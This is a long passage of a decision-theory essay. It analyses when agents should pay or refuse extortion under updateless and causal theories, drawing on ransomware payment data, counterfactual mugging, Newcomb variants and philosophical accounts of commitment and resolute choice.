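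Defenders of refusal reply that indiscriminate threats can't last. If most targets refuse, someone who threatens all of them keeps paying to carry out threats and seldom collects, so she stops or goes broke. Whether this argument works depends on how much it costs her to carry out a threat. If she demands a payment of D and always carries out the threat, at cost C, when a target refuses, then threatening everybody is profitable only if the share of targets who pay is greater than C/(C + D).

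The table gives this figure for the two blackmail cases and for Alice's threat to wipe out Bob's fortune.

| Case | Demand | Harm to target | Harm to threatener | Target should refuse if *r*/*s* is below | Threatening everybody profits if the share who pay is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | $150 million | 66.7% | 60% |
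| Alice and Bob | $1,000 | $10,000 | $500 | 10% | 33.3% |

The reply is strongest against mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer who threatens everybody loses money once slightly more than one target in a thousand refuses, so indiscriminate blackmail should be rare wherever refusers are at all common. Alice's threats, however, would stay profitable until two thirds of her targets refused. *Factors of extortion scenarios* offers a similar test, under which extortion works well only if, among other things, the threatener can gain a lot relative to what she can lose and the threat hurts the target much more than it hurts her. Alice's scheme meets both conditions, while the mechanical blackmailer's meets neither.

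The reply also describes a population in which most targets already refuse. Where most targets pay, threatening everybody is profitable, so a high share of threateners are indiscriminate. An updateless agent that knows this will pay too, which helps keep the practice profitable. Either situation can sustain itself. An agent whose policy doesn't affect other targets can't change the share of indiscriminate threateners. Under FDT, an agent that shares its decision algorithm with many other targets can treat its choice as settling what all of them do. Its refusal would then make threatening everybody unprofitable, but only if enough targets share the algorithm.

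The obvious real case to check is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs now also steal data and threaten to publish it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) reports figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis showing that in 2025 the share of victims who paid fell from 63% to 29% while the number of victims rose by half. Chainalysis calls the attackers "highly opportunistic" and says they exploit whatever exposed systems and new software flaws they come across, which is very different from studying each target to see whether it would pay.

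Total ransomware payments barely changed from 2024 to 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* puts the first count for 2025 at about $820 million, compared with $813 million at the first count for 2024. Claimed attacks grew by 50%, so gangs attacked more even as their average takings per attack fell by roughly a third.

If an attacker asks for $60,000, about the median payment in 2025, and 29% of victims pay, an attack brings in $17,400 on average. The attack is profitable if it costs less than that, and leaving a victim's files encrypted costs the attacker almost nothing. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a market split between cheap, high-volume campaigns against medium-sized companies and expensive, targeted intrusions against large ones. The high-volume gangs are close to indiscriminate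 threateners, and they get paid more often than average, so careful extortionists aren't the only ones who profit.

Estimates of how many victims refuse vary by source. In ASCII.jp's Japanese interview *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), a specialist at Coveware, which helps companies respond to such attacks, said that only 19% of its clients paid in the second quarter of 2026. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the average of the previous four years. Payments have also been falling for only a year or two, which is a short time for a criminal trade to die out, and the gangs may yet find that it no longer pays. But the figures do rule out the idea that indiscriminate threats vanish promptly once most victims in a sample refuse.

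Most of these victims don't seem to be refusing on principle, either. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the low rate partly to doubts about what victims get for paying. When police broke up the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept the data of victims who had paid to have it deleted. In June 2026 the software company Klue reportedly paid a gang called Icarus to delete stolen customer records, after which a second group produced samples of them. When attackers had only stolen data, 15% of Coveware's clients paid.

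If the harm still follows in a fraction *f* of the cases where the target pays, the refusal condition can allow for this by setting the cost of paying at D + *f* × L instead of D. If attackers can't observe a victim's policy, so that *r* equals *s*, and they demand $60,000 under threat of a $100,000 loss, the victim should refuse when payment fails to prevent the harm more than 40% of the time. An updateful victim would do the same. Such refusals may still discourage the gangs, but they aren't evidence that anyone is following an updateless policy.

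### Threats against a group

A threatener who deals with many targets may have a further reason to carry out a threat, because the other targets are watching. The post *Blackmail, continued* uses American plea bargaining as an example. Prosecutors pile up charges so that a defendant faces an enormous sentence, then offer a lesser charge in exchange for a guilty plea. To keep the threat effective, they occasionally have to try someone who rejects the offer and obtain the enormous sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that he will never plead guilty doesn't escape the threat, and prosecutors may choose him as the example.

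One reader objected that charging people under valid laws isn't obviously blackmail. Under the definition used here, it is extortion only to the extent that the prosecutor would not otherwise have pursued the extra charges. If she would have pursued them anyway, she is giving the defendant a warning, and refusing to plead guilty would not protect him.

According to the post, if every defendant were a UDT agent, all of them would refuse and prosecutors would have no reason to make the threat. Prosecutors would also leave UDT agents alone if everyone were perfectly rational and could read everyone else's mind, because punishing UDT agents would then not influence the other defendants. Neither condition holds, so even a perfect UDT agent must apparently give in sometimes.

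A commenter on the post imagines 10 UDT agents among 1,000 CDT agents. Suppose a threatener demands $1,000 from each of them, and the thousand will pay only if they see her punish the ten who refuse. She collects $1,000,000, so punishing the ten is worthwhile if it costs her less than $100,000 each. She would let them go if it cost $1,000,000 each, as it does for the mechanical blackmailer. But she would punish them if it cost only what a prosecutor spends to add a few charges to a trial that is going ahead anyway. In that case *r* is as high as *s* for the ten refusers, or higher if she looks for people to make an example of, and by the updateless calculation they should pay.

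It would help the refusers if they could prove to the threatener that they are refusers, but as another commenter pointed out, the CDT agents also have to know that she can tell the two kinds apart. Otherwise they will see a refuser go free and conclude that they can refuse too, and she will punish the refuser to prevent that.

The group could also organize. By one commenter's estimate, more than 90% of American criminal cases end in plea bargains, so if all defendants insisted on a trial, the courts could not handle them all. But each defendant would do better by quietly taking a deal while the rest held out. A less demanding scheme would be for the group to pay the members who would lose least by refusing, though this too needs enough contributors to make a difference.

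Some threats against groups don't favor the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a case in which Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten don't act together, she can threaten them separately, and none of them has to worry about what happens to the others. Threatening all ten at once is harder, because each may hope that the rest will pay, and because paying is useless if someone else's refusal makes her press the button. Suppose she wants $100 from each and will press it unless all ten pay. If each of the other nine pays with probability 70%, the chance that all nine pay is only about 4%. Paying $100 then reduces a person's expected loss from the button by only $40, so even an updateful agent would keep the money.

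### Refusing some threats and paying others

An agent can adopt a policy of paying in response to some blackmail letters and refusing others. Suppose that in the earlier population, where 1% of blackmailers are indiscriminate, those blackmailers send a printed circular while the forecasters write personal letters. An agent that pays when it receives a circular and refuses when it receives a personal letter expects to lose $10 to the indiscriminate blackmailers and $891 through the forecasters' mistakes. Its total expected loss is $901, compared with $1,000 if it always paid and $10,900 if it always refused.

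But a forecaster who works this out will have a circular printed, and once all of them have done so, the agent is paying everybody again. The policy saves money only if paying these threats doesn't make them more common. A driver who swerves to avoid a falling rock doesn't cause more rocks to fall, but if people learn that he swerves, someone who wants the road to herself may start rolling rocks down the hill. To respond well, he has to know whether somebody pushed the rock expecting him to swerve, which may be hard to find out in time.

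An agent can also distinguish threats by the size of the demand. Mechanical blackmail fixes the demand at $1,000, but a real blackmailer chooses it. An agent that pays whenever the demand is less than the harm would pay $999,000, and a blackmailer who can foresee this has no reason to ask for only $1,000. So even an agent that should pay small demands has a reason to refuse large ones.

Suppose again that 1% of blackmailers are indiscriminate and always ask for $1,000, and that the other 99% forecast perfectly and ask for as much as the agent will pay. An agent that will pay up to $1,000 loses $1,000 to either kind. If it lowers its limit to $500, it saves $500 when it meets a forecaster but suffers the $1,000,000 loss when it meets an indiscriminate blackmailer, for an expected loss of $10,495. Its best limit is therefore $1,000, the smallest that satisfies the blackmailers it can't influence.

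### Paying with a fixed probability

A target can also pay at random, with a probability just low enough that making the threat isn't profitable. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers race toward each other, and each either swerves or drives on. If both drive on, they crash and each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. The fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver an average of 2.

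Suppose one driver, the aggressor, commits to driving on instead of agreeing to the coin. If the other driver, the target, swerves with probability *p*, the aggressor expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is less than the fair 2 when *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. So the target swerves 97% of the time. The aggressor then gets 1.85 on average and would have done better with the coin. The target gets −3.97, which is worse than the −1 it would get by always swerving but far better than the −100 it would get by never swerving. An aggressor who understands this policy in advance has no reason to make the commitment, so both drivers can expect 2 each from the coin.

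For extortion, the rule is to pay with a probability slightly below C/(C + D), the same fraction that determined when threatening everybody is profitable. In mechanical blackmail, that means paying 99.9% of the time. The blackmailer then gains an average of $999 per threat from payments and loses $1,000 from refusals, for a net loss of $1. An agent that does receive a threat expects to lose $1,999.

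This policy costs about $22 in the population with 1% indiscriminate blackmailers, where flat refusal cost about $10,900 and flat payment $1,000. Profit-seeking blackmailers stay away, except for the few who misjudge the agent, and the agent nearly always pays those who would have threatened it regardless. Paying 99% of the time raises the agent's expected loss to about $120 but adds a margin of safety. Each threat then costs the blackmailer about $9,000 on average, so she would have to misjudge the agent's policy badly to think a threat worth trying.

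Paying with a probability low enough to make the threat unprofitable on average looks like a much better answer to indiscriminate threats than always paying or always refusing, but it requires a lot from both parties. The target has to know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If it knows nothing about this, it can't calculate a safe probability, and refusing outright is the only policy it can be sure doesn't reward the threat. The threatener has to understand the policy and care about her average return. A blackmailer who sends the letter whenever she is "quite sure" of payment might well send it to an agent that pays 99.9% of the time. She must also be unable to predict the target's random choice, or she will send the letter only when the target is going to pay.

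Randomizing also helps least when the threat is cheap to carry out. If Bob paid Alice more than a third of the time, her threat would be profitable. At that limit, he would expect to lose about $7,000 of his $10,000 if she threatened him anyway. When carrying out the threat costs nothing, as when files just stay encrypted, the safe probability of paying falls almost to zero, and the target is back to refusing.

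Even in the favorable case, the target must be willing to refuse when its randomized policy calls for refusal. One time in a thousand, an agent in mechanical blackmail will follow that policy by refusing to pay $1,000 after the letter has arrived, and will lose $1,000,000.

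## The comparison with counterfactual mugging

An agent that refuses a real threat and takes the full loss gets nothing in return, because its policy benefits it only in the cases where no threat came. Decision theorists usually discuss this kind of sacrifice using a problem that contains no threat, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009).

Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only when Omega reports that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

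A policy of keeping the $100 is worth nothing either way. A policy of paying is worth:

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

An updateless agent therefore pays. A CDT or EDT agent keeps its money because it knows the coin landed tails and paying will bring it nothing. Nesov stipulated that the agent will never meet Omega again and that nothing else in reality depends on what it does, which rules out the ordinary reasons for paying. He asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit could be an example of winning.

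One reader answered by imagining Omega saying that it would have paid $10,000, but had worked out that the agent would refuse to pay on tails. Anyone in that position would wish to be the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when asked. Another reader replied that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely because the coin has already landed.

### When the forecaster never errs

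Refusing a perfect blackmailer is more like one-boxing in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes than like paying Omega. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the first. A CDT or EDT agent would take both boxes if it saw them full, so it finds the second one empty. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 and gets $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an FDT agent refuses mechanical blackmail for the same reason.

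Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that transparent Newcomb has the same structure as a problem of Derek Parfit's, in which a driver will rescue a man dying in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he is safe in town. Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes in transparent Newcomb. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains this, since a death in the desert is vivid and cheating a rescuer seems wrong.

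In each of these problems, the agent with the apparently costly policy ends up better off in its own life. The refuser gets no letter and keeps its $1,000. But the agent in transparent Newcomb sees two full boxes and leaves money behind, whereas the refuser never gets the chance to refuse. It seems odd for an agent holding a letter to choose an act that would have prevented the letter from arriving.

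Soares addresses this in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To decide what to do, a forecaster has to imagine the agent in situations that may never happen. If the agent would refuse in the imagined situation, that situation contradicts the forecaster's accuracy and intentions, so she doesn't bring it about. Soares writes that forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked".

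### When the forecaster sometimes errs

That answer doesn't help an agent with a real letter from a fallible blackmailer. She forecast payment, she was wrong, and the program is running. Suppose again that she threatens every payer and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of refusers. Compared with a policy of paying, a policy of refusing has two possible effects:

- With probability 99.91%, she forecasts correctly and sends nothing, and the agent saves $1,000.
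- With probability 0.09%, she sends the letter anyway, and the agent loses $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, which leaves it $999,000 worse off.

The net gain is 0.9991 × $1,000 − 0.0009 × $999,000 = $999.10 − $899.10 = $100. Out of 10,000 agents with this policy, 9,991 save $1,000 each and nine lose an extra $999,000 each. Those nine are in the same position as the agent that Omega asks for $100. Their policy was a good bet, but they lost the bet, and only their luckier counterparts gain.

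Transparent Newcomb is different even when the predictor sometimes errs. If she is right 99% of the time, a policy of leaving the $1,000 is worth about $990,000 and a policy of taking both boxes about $11,000. An agent that follows the first policy and sees two full boxes knows that she predicted it correctly, and it leaves with $1,000,000. It gives up the $1,000 only after a correct prediction, whereas an agent that refuses extortion gives something up only if the predictor was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the FDT calculation is the same in both problems, but following it is much more demanding for the agent holding the letter.

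Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes all-upside from mixed-upside updateless reasoning, a general distinction that fits these cases. The reasoning is all-upside when the agent gains in the same situation where it decides. It is mixed-upside when the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, so the claim of a higher expected value depends entirely on the agent's prior. In the comments, Demski adds that all-upside choices require no trade-offs and remain good however the probabilities shift.

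This suggests testing whether the updateless policy does at least as well as the alternative in every possible outcome of the factors that the agent's policy cannot affect.

| Case | What the policy can't affect | Gain or loss from the updateless policy | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, perfect predictor | Nothing relevant | +$999,000 | All-upside |
| Mechanical blackmail, perfect predictor | Nothing relevant | +$1,000 | All-upside |
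| Mechanical blackmail, 0.09% error | Whether she misjudges a refuser | +$1,000 if not, −$999,000 if so | Mixed-upside |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin | +$10,000 on heads, −$100 on tails | Mixed-upside |

By this test, transparent Newcomb with a fallible predictor is also a gamble, but an agent looking at two full boxes has already won it. One commenter objected to Demski that the gains go to a different possible self in both kinds of case. On this view, the important difference is whether the agent can rule out its situation by choosing differently. An agent facing Omega can't, and neither can an agent whose letter came by mistake.

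### How a coin differs from an extortionist

In mechanical blackmail, the agent's policy changes the probability that a letter arrives, because the extortionist responds to incentives. In counterfactual mugging, a coin toss determines whether Omega asks for the money, so Omega asks half the time whatever the policy is, and the policy changes only what the agent receives on heads. An agent that refuses blackmail therefore has a familiar justification that the agent facing Omega lacks: its policy deters people from threatening it. But if the agent already holds a letter, deterrence has failed in its case. Deterrence explains why the agent's counterparts gain from the policy, but the agent itself gets none of that gain.

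The two problems also differ in their stakes. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 and offers $10,000 at even odds. In mechanical blackmail, an agent that refuses risks 999 times what it stands to save, at odds of about 1,110 to one in its favor. Weighted by probability, the gains are 100 times the losses in counterfactual mugging but only about 1.1 times the losses in mechanical blackmail.

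An agent might care somewhat about outcomes it knows are not actual, but give them only a fraction *w* of the weight its prior would give them. It pays Omega if *w* × ½ × $10,000 is more than ½ × $100, so *w* need only exceed 1%. It refuses the mechanical blackmailer if *w* × $999.10 is more than $899.10, which requires *w* to be above about 90%. An agent with *w* between these thresholds pays both Omega and the blackmailer. Willingness to lose $100 for the sake of a counterpart is therefore poor evidence that an agent would accept a $1,000,000 loss by refusing the blackmailer.

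The comparison reverses in the stock-market case, where the demand is $100 million and the harm is $150 million. At the same error rate, refusing gives a 0.09% chance of losing an extra $50 million and a 99.91% chance of saving $100 million, so any *w* above about 0.05% is enough. The high cost of refusing in mechanical blackmail comes from the figures in that case and isn't a feature of all extortion.

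Nesov's readers also raised the stakes of his problem. In one version, Omega would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but now asks the agent to murder 15 people. One reader replied that anyone who seems to face such a request is more likely to have gone insane than to be really facing it. Another called this a dodge and asked what a sane agent should do. The first reader's reply is good practical advice, but it leaves open whether a gain in a branch that never happened could justify the murders.

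### Refusing extortion without paying the mugger

Many people feel that they should refuse extortion and also keep the $100. A principle that supports both is hard to find.

One candidate principle is to follow a policy only when it has no downside, and Demski notes that decision theories of this kind can be built. An agent that follows the principle would refuse a perfect blackmailer and decline to pay Omega. But if the blackmailer has any chance of error, refusing becomes a gamble, and the agent pays. A blackmailer who errs once in a billion cases could safely threaten the agent, which would pay $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of a tenth of a cent. Under this principle, the agent refuses only blackmailers who never threaten refusers, so it has no reason to refuse a threat that has already been made.

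Another candidate is to count a policy's effect on whether the agent's situation arises, but ignore its effect on what happens in other situations. This separates the two cases as intended, because a policy can affect whether a blackmailer makes a threat but not how a coin lands. But a mixed case makes it look arbitrary. Suppose the researcher in the stock-market case tosses a coin. On tails, he deploys the virus whatever he predicts. On heads, he deploys it only if he predicts payment. Paying costs $100 million either way. Refusing costs $150 million on tails and nothing on heads, for an average of $75 million.

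By the second principle, the agent should refuse, because a policy of refusing halves its chance of an attack. If the agent refuses and the virus arrives, it knows that the coin landed tails. It gives up $50 million so that its counterpart on heads can save $100 million, just as it gives up $100 for its counterpart's sake when it pays Omega. Someone who refuses the extortion but doesn't pay Omega needs a reason to care about one counterpart and not the other.

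That reason might be a dislike of rewarding extortionists. This position is coherent, but it bases refusal on what the agent wants after the threat, and the payoffs in mechanical blackmail already reflect everything the agent wants. An agent that disliked rewarding extortionists enough would refuse under CDT too.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explore a way to favor the best policy without caring about anything unreal. If a predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its act causes the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that gives the two possibilities equal probability takes one box, since that is worth $499,500 more than taking both. (This assumes that a simulated agent wants the original to do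 well.)

The idea implies that the agent should pay in counterfactual mugging. Omega simulates asking the agent for $100 if the coin lands heads, and really asks if it lands tails. An agent that hears the request is equally likely to be in the simulation or in reality, so paying is worth $4,950 more in expectation than refusing.

Mechanical blackmail with a perfect predictor gives a less definite result, because the agent's expectation about whether it will pay confirms itself either way. If the agent expects to pay, it expects one simulated letter and one real one, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. Refusing would save the original agent $1,000 if this is the simulation and cost $999,000 if it is not, so the agent pays. If the agent expects to refuse, it concludes that it is in the simulation, since no real letter ever reaches a refuser. Refusing in the simulation keeps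 the letter from being sent, so the agent refuses.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this reasoning always permits the policy that is best ex ante, but it may permit others too. The approach therefore gives stronger support for paying Omega than for refusing the blackmailer, which is the opposite of what many people want.

It also works only if the forecast varies continuously with the agent's probability of performing each act. But a blackmailer who sends the letter only when she is "quite sure" of payment may switch abruptly at some cutoff. Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems with abrupt changes, no reasonable beliefs about being simulated would always allow a CDT agent to follow the best policy.

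### Whether branches known not to be actual should count

The case for counting them is easier to see in a game that needs no Omega. In Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is very good at working out how she plays, then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, she does best to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses only 25 cents.

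*Embedded Agency* treats Alice's card game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. To keep her card secret, Alice has to give up 25 cents when she holds a low card so that she would do better if she had drawn a high one, which she knows she didn't. People who say "no comment" even when they have nothing to hide are doing something similar, although in everyday life the practice also benefits them later.

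Caring about what would have happened can also be coherent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that such preferences can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice if the outcomes being ranked include what would have happened under other decisions. This makes the preferences permissible but not required.

A more ambitious argument uses a symmetrical version of Nesov's problem called the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way, while one that considers only its own branch never pays and gets nothing. This is a serious problem for the view that other branches are always irrelevant to a choice.

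The symmetrical version doesn't show that the agent should pay in Nesov's original problem, because in the symmetrical version a policy of paying benefits the agent however the coin lands. The agent can pay out of self-interest, as long as it recognizes that it decides the same way on heads and on tails. One reader of *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, a later variant, thought it amounted to Omega demanding $1 under threat of $1,000,000 in damage. That comparison also leaves out what makes Nesov's problem hard, since an agent that pays $1 to avoid such damage benefits in its own branch.

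Those who would keep the $100 accept that an agent with their policy would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but they say this no longer matters because it landed tails. Nesov strengthened their case by stipulating that the coin is deterministic, so that even if many parallel worlds exist, it lands tails in nearly all of them, and no real person receives the $10,000.

Soares's correspondent in the MIRI exchange says the same about FDT in general, calling it the best algorithm ex ante but arguing that someone who cares only about how their own life goes from here should do whatever is best given what they have learned. Schwarz calls FDT's advice in both blackmail and transparent Newcomb "insane". The two cases must be judged alike only if the blackmailer never errs. If she sometimes does, a critic can accept FDT's advice in transparent Newcomb, where the agent ends up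 rich, and still reject it for an agent who has received the blackmail letter.

The objection seems strong to me as an account of what benefits the agent after the coin has landed, but by the same reasoning, Alice should show her low card. Anyone who accepts the objection must therefore accept that agents who reason this way can't keep such secrets unless something else commits them to secrecy.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

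The argument that paying is a good bet also depends on where the agent's probabilities come from. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* traces the probability of one half in Nesov's calculation to the time before the toss, when either result was still possible. Suppose Omega instead looks up the 10,000th digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on an even digit. An agent that doesn't know the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so paying again has an expected value of $4,950. But if the digit is even, it could never have been odd, so paying benefits a counterpart who couldn't have existed.

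An agent willing to pay here must decide how much arithmetic to disregard. One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* imagines Omega asking for $1 and saying that it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4. It would be foolish to pay because of a prior that leaves open whether 4 is prime. Demski finds no clear line between this case and harder ones. If the question is whether some huge number is prime, the agent could run any number of quick checks before choosing its policy. It needs to run some of them to choose sensibly, but if it runs enough to learn the answer, it will refuse to pay.

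Another commenter tried to settle the matter by imagining an agent that can use only short proofs and faces a mathematical "coin" whose value takes a long proof to establish. The agent pays, but for a bad reason. It can't prove that the coin's value is hard to establish, so it can't work out what would happen if it refused. Demski replied that an agent might reasonably guess from experience that a problem is hard. That seems right, but it leaves open how long the agent should think before choosing its policy.

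Mechanical blackmail raises the same difficulty whenever the forecaster's errors aren't random. An error rate of 0.09% could mean that nine forecasts in every 10,000 go wrong by chance, or that her method always misjudges nine kinds of agent in every 10,000. An agent of one of those kinds was certain to get a letter even if its policy was to refuse, just as the digit was certain to be even. The 0.09% then measures only what the agent didn't know about her method. The agent can still call refusal a good bet, but only under a prior that leaves out how she judges agents like itself.

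The prior can change the answer even when no mathematics is involved. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With the original stakes, paying Omega is the better policy only if the agent's chance of meeting No-mega instead is below about 33%. An updateless agent counts that possibility even when it is standing in front of Omega and knows that it hasn't met No-mega. It also counts the possibility of meeting indiscriminate blackmailers, so it may pay a blackmailer who forecasts carefully because of the others it might have met.

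### Why XOR blackmail is a poor test

People sometimes cite XOR blackmail, the case of the termite letter, as another example of an updateless agent resisting extortion. The agent does refuse, but so does an ordinary CDT agent that updates on everything it sees.

In the MIRI exchange, Soares describes the agent's policy as a choice between two pairs of possible worlds. With a perfect predictor, an agent that would pay either gets a letter and has no termites, or has termites and gets no letter. An agent that would refuse either gets a letter and has termites, or has neither. The chance of termites is the same in both pairs.

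The original version, which Soares and Fallenstein call *evidential blackmail*, shows how expensive a policy of paying can be. An agent that trades on the stock market faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether the scandal is coming writes to the agent asking for $100 million. The researcher sends this message only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of $0.6 million, all of it from the scandal. A policy of paying has an expected cost of $100.2 million, because the agent also pays the researcher in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal.

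CDT and FDT agents refuse for different reasons, because only the FDT agent treats the termite letter as depending on its policy. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this by asking what each agent would say if it had refused to pay and the house was infested. The FDT agent would say that if it had been going to pay, no letter would have come. The CDT agent would say that if it had paid, the letter would still have come, the house would still have had termites, and it would have lost another $1,000.

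A CDT agent refuses the termite letter but pays the mechanical blackmailer, so refusing the letter is evidence that an agent is updateless only if the agent is known to follow EDT. An EDT agent pays if it updates on the letter, but refuses if it chooses its policy using its prior, because neither policy is evidence about whether there are termites and paying costs more.

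## What makes an earlier policy govern the later choice

An agent may decide to refuse blackmail long before it receives a threat. Once the threat arrives, the agent can still pay, and paying would leave it far better off than refusing. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what could make the agent keep to its policy then. Refusal is a rational act on some of these accounts. On others it is irrational, or not an act at all, but the agent had good reason to bring it about.

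### Devices, drugs and dispositions

An external device is the simplest thing that could hold the agent to its policy. For example, the agent could have its bank block all payments to strangers, with nobody able to lift the block within 24 hours. The block is worth up to $1,000 against the perfect blackmailer, but only $100 against one who mistakenly threatens 0.09% of refusers.

Philosophers call this *binding*, and Meacham says the word could mean two things. An agent might have extra acts available, each of which takes it straight to the outcome of some plan, or it might have unusual willpower and always do what it planned. The bank block is an extra act. Setting it up was rational, but once the letter arrives the agent has no choice left to assess. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* compares a bound agent to an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding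 anything. He thinks a rational agent might end up taking one box in Newcomb's problem but could not rationally decide to do so. The same would apply to refusing the blackmailer.

A change of character can replace the device. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a robber who orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one until he does. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family even if he gets the gold, since they could report the robber's car to the police. Remembering Schelling's work on bargaining, the man swallows a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. He tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children because he loves them. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, though what the man does under the drug is still irrational.

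Parfit's robber can still decide what to do after he sees the drug take effect, but the blackmailer's program runs regardless of the drug. An agent that took the drug after the letter arrived would lose $1,000,000, so in mechanical blackmail the drug helps only if the blackmailer accounts for it when predicting what the agent will do.

David Gauthier disagreed with Parfit about acts of this kind. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he defended *constrained maximization*, a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, even when cheating them would benefit the agent more. He argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. By that argument, an agent with good reason to become a refuser acts rationally when it refuses.

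Gauthier later added a condition that changes the result for blackmail. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he held that sticking to a plan is rational only if the agent can still expect to do better than if it had never adopted the plan. He used this test to argue that people should keep their assurances but should not carry out threats that have failed. The man in the desert passes the test when he pays his rescuer, because without a plan to pay he would be dead. An agent that receives a blackmail letter by mistake fails it by refusing, because refusing will cost $1,000,000 and the agent would have lost only $1,000 if it had never planned to refuse. The test therefore rules out refusal in exactly the cases where the policy of refusing has turned out badly.

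### Foreseeing the payment or sticking to the plan

An agent that follows *sophisticated choice* works backward from its last decision. It predicts what it will do at each later point and picks the best plan that it would carry out, so it never abandons a plan. In mechanical blackmail, it foresees that it will pay once the letter arrives, so it doesn't count refusal among its options. It buys the bank block if someone offers one at a good price. Otherwise it loses $1,000, as it expected.

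Schwarz calls a plan *rationally choosable* if it would be a rational choice for an agent picking among whole plans, and *rationally implementable* if the agent could rationally do what the plan requires at every step. He defines these terms for simple cases in which the agent learns nothing relevant along the way, but they also fit blackmail, where refusal is choosable but not implementable for an agent that follows CDT or EDT.

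Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of *resolute choice* holds that an agent can rationally plan to refuse and then refuse because that was the plan, even though paying would now have better results. Meacham shows that a CDT agent can't simply add this resolve to its existing theory. Refusing after the letter arrives violates CDT, so resolute choice is a rival theory to CDT.

A resolute refuser also differs from the automaton that Schwarz describes. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, argues that a past decision has rational authority over what the agent does later. The agent remains in rational control when it acts, rather than being controlled by a mechanism that the decision set off. This describes resolute refusal well, but someone who has received a letter threatening $1,000,000 in damage will want to know why the earlier decision has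 that authority.

Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines several arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. According to some of them, it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. These arguments give some support for refusing blackmail, because people normally reconsider when something happens that they hadn't planned for, and the plan to refuse was made for exactly this letter. But an agent that does reconsider will find that paying saves $999,000, and these arguments then give it no reason to refuse.

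Other arguments evaluate ways of deliberating instead of single acts. They hold that it is rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating even against one's present preferences, which resembles the case for choosing by policy. Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another. Before the extortion letter arrives, the agent can see that a policy of refusing is best, but it has nothing to refuse. By the time it has to act, it knows that the policy did not prevent the letter.

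Resolute choice also has a practical limitation, because it requires an actual plan and someone who has never thought about blackmail has no plan to stick to.

### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* fills this gap. It instructs the agent to do whatever it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to, whether or not it ever considered the matter. Let S be a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The agent picks the strategy with the highest value of

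Σ P₀(*w* : S) × U₀(*w*),

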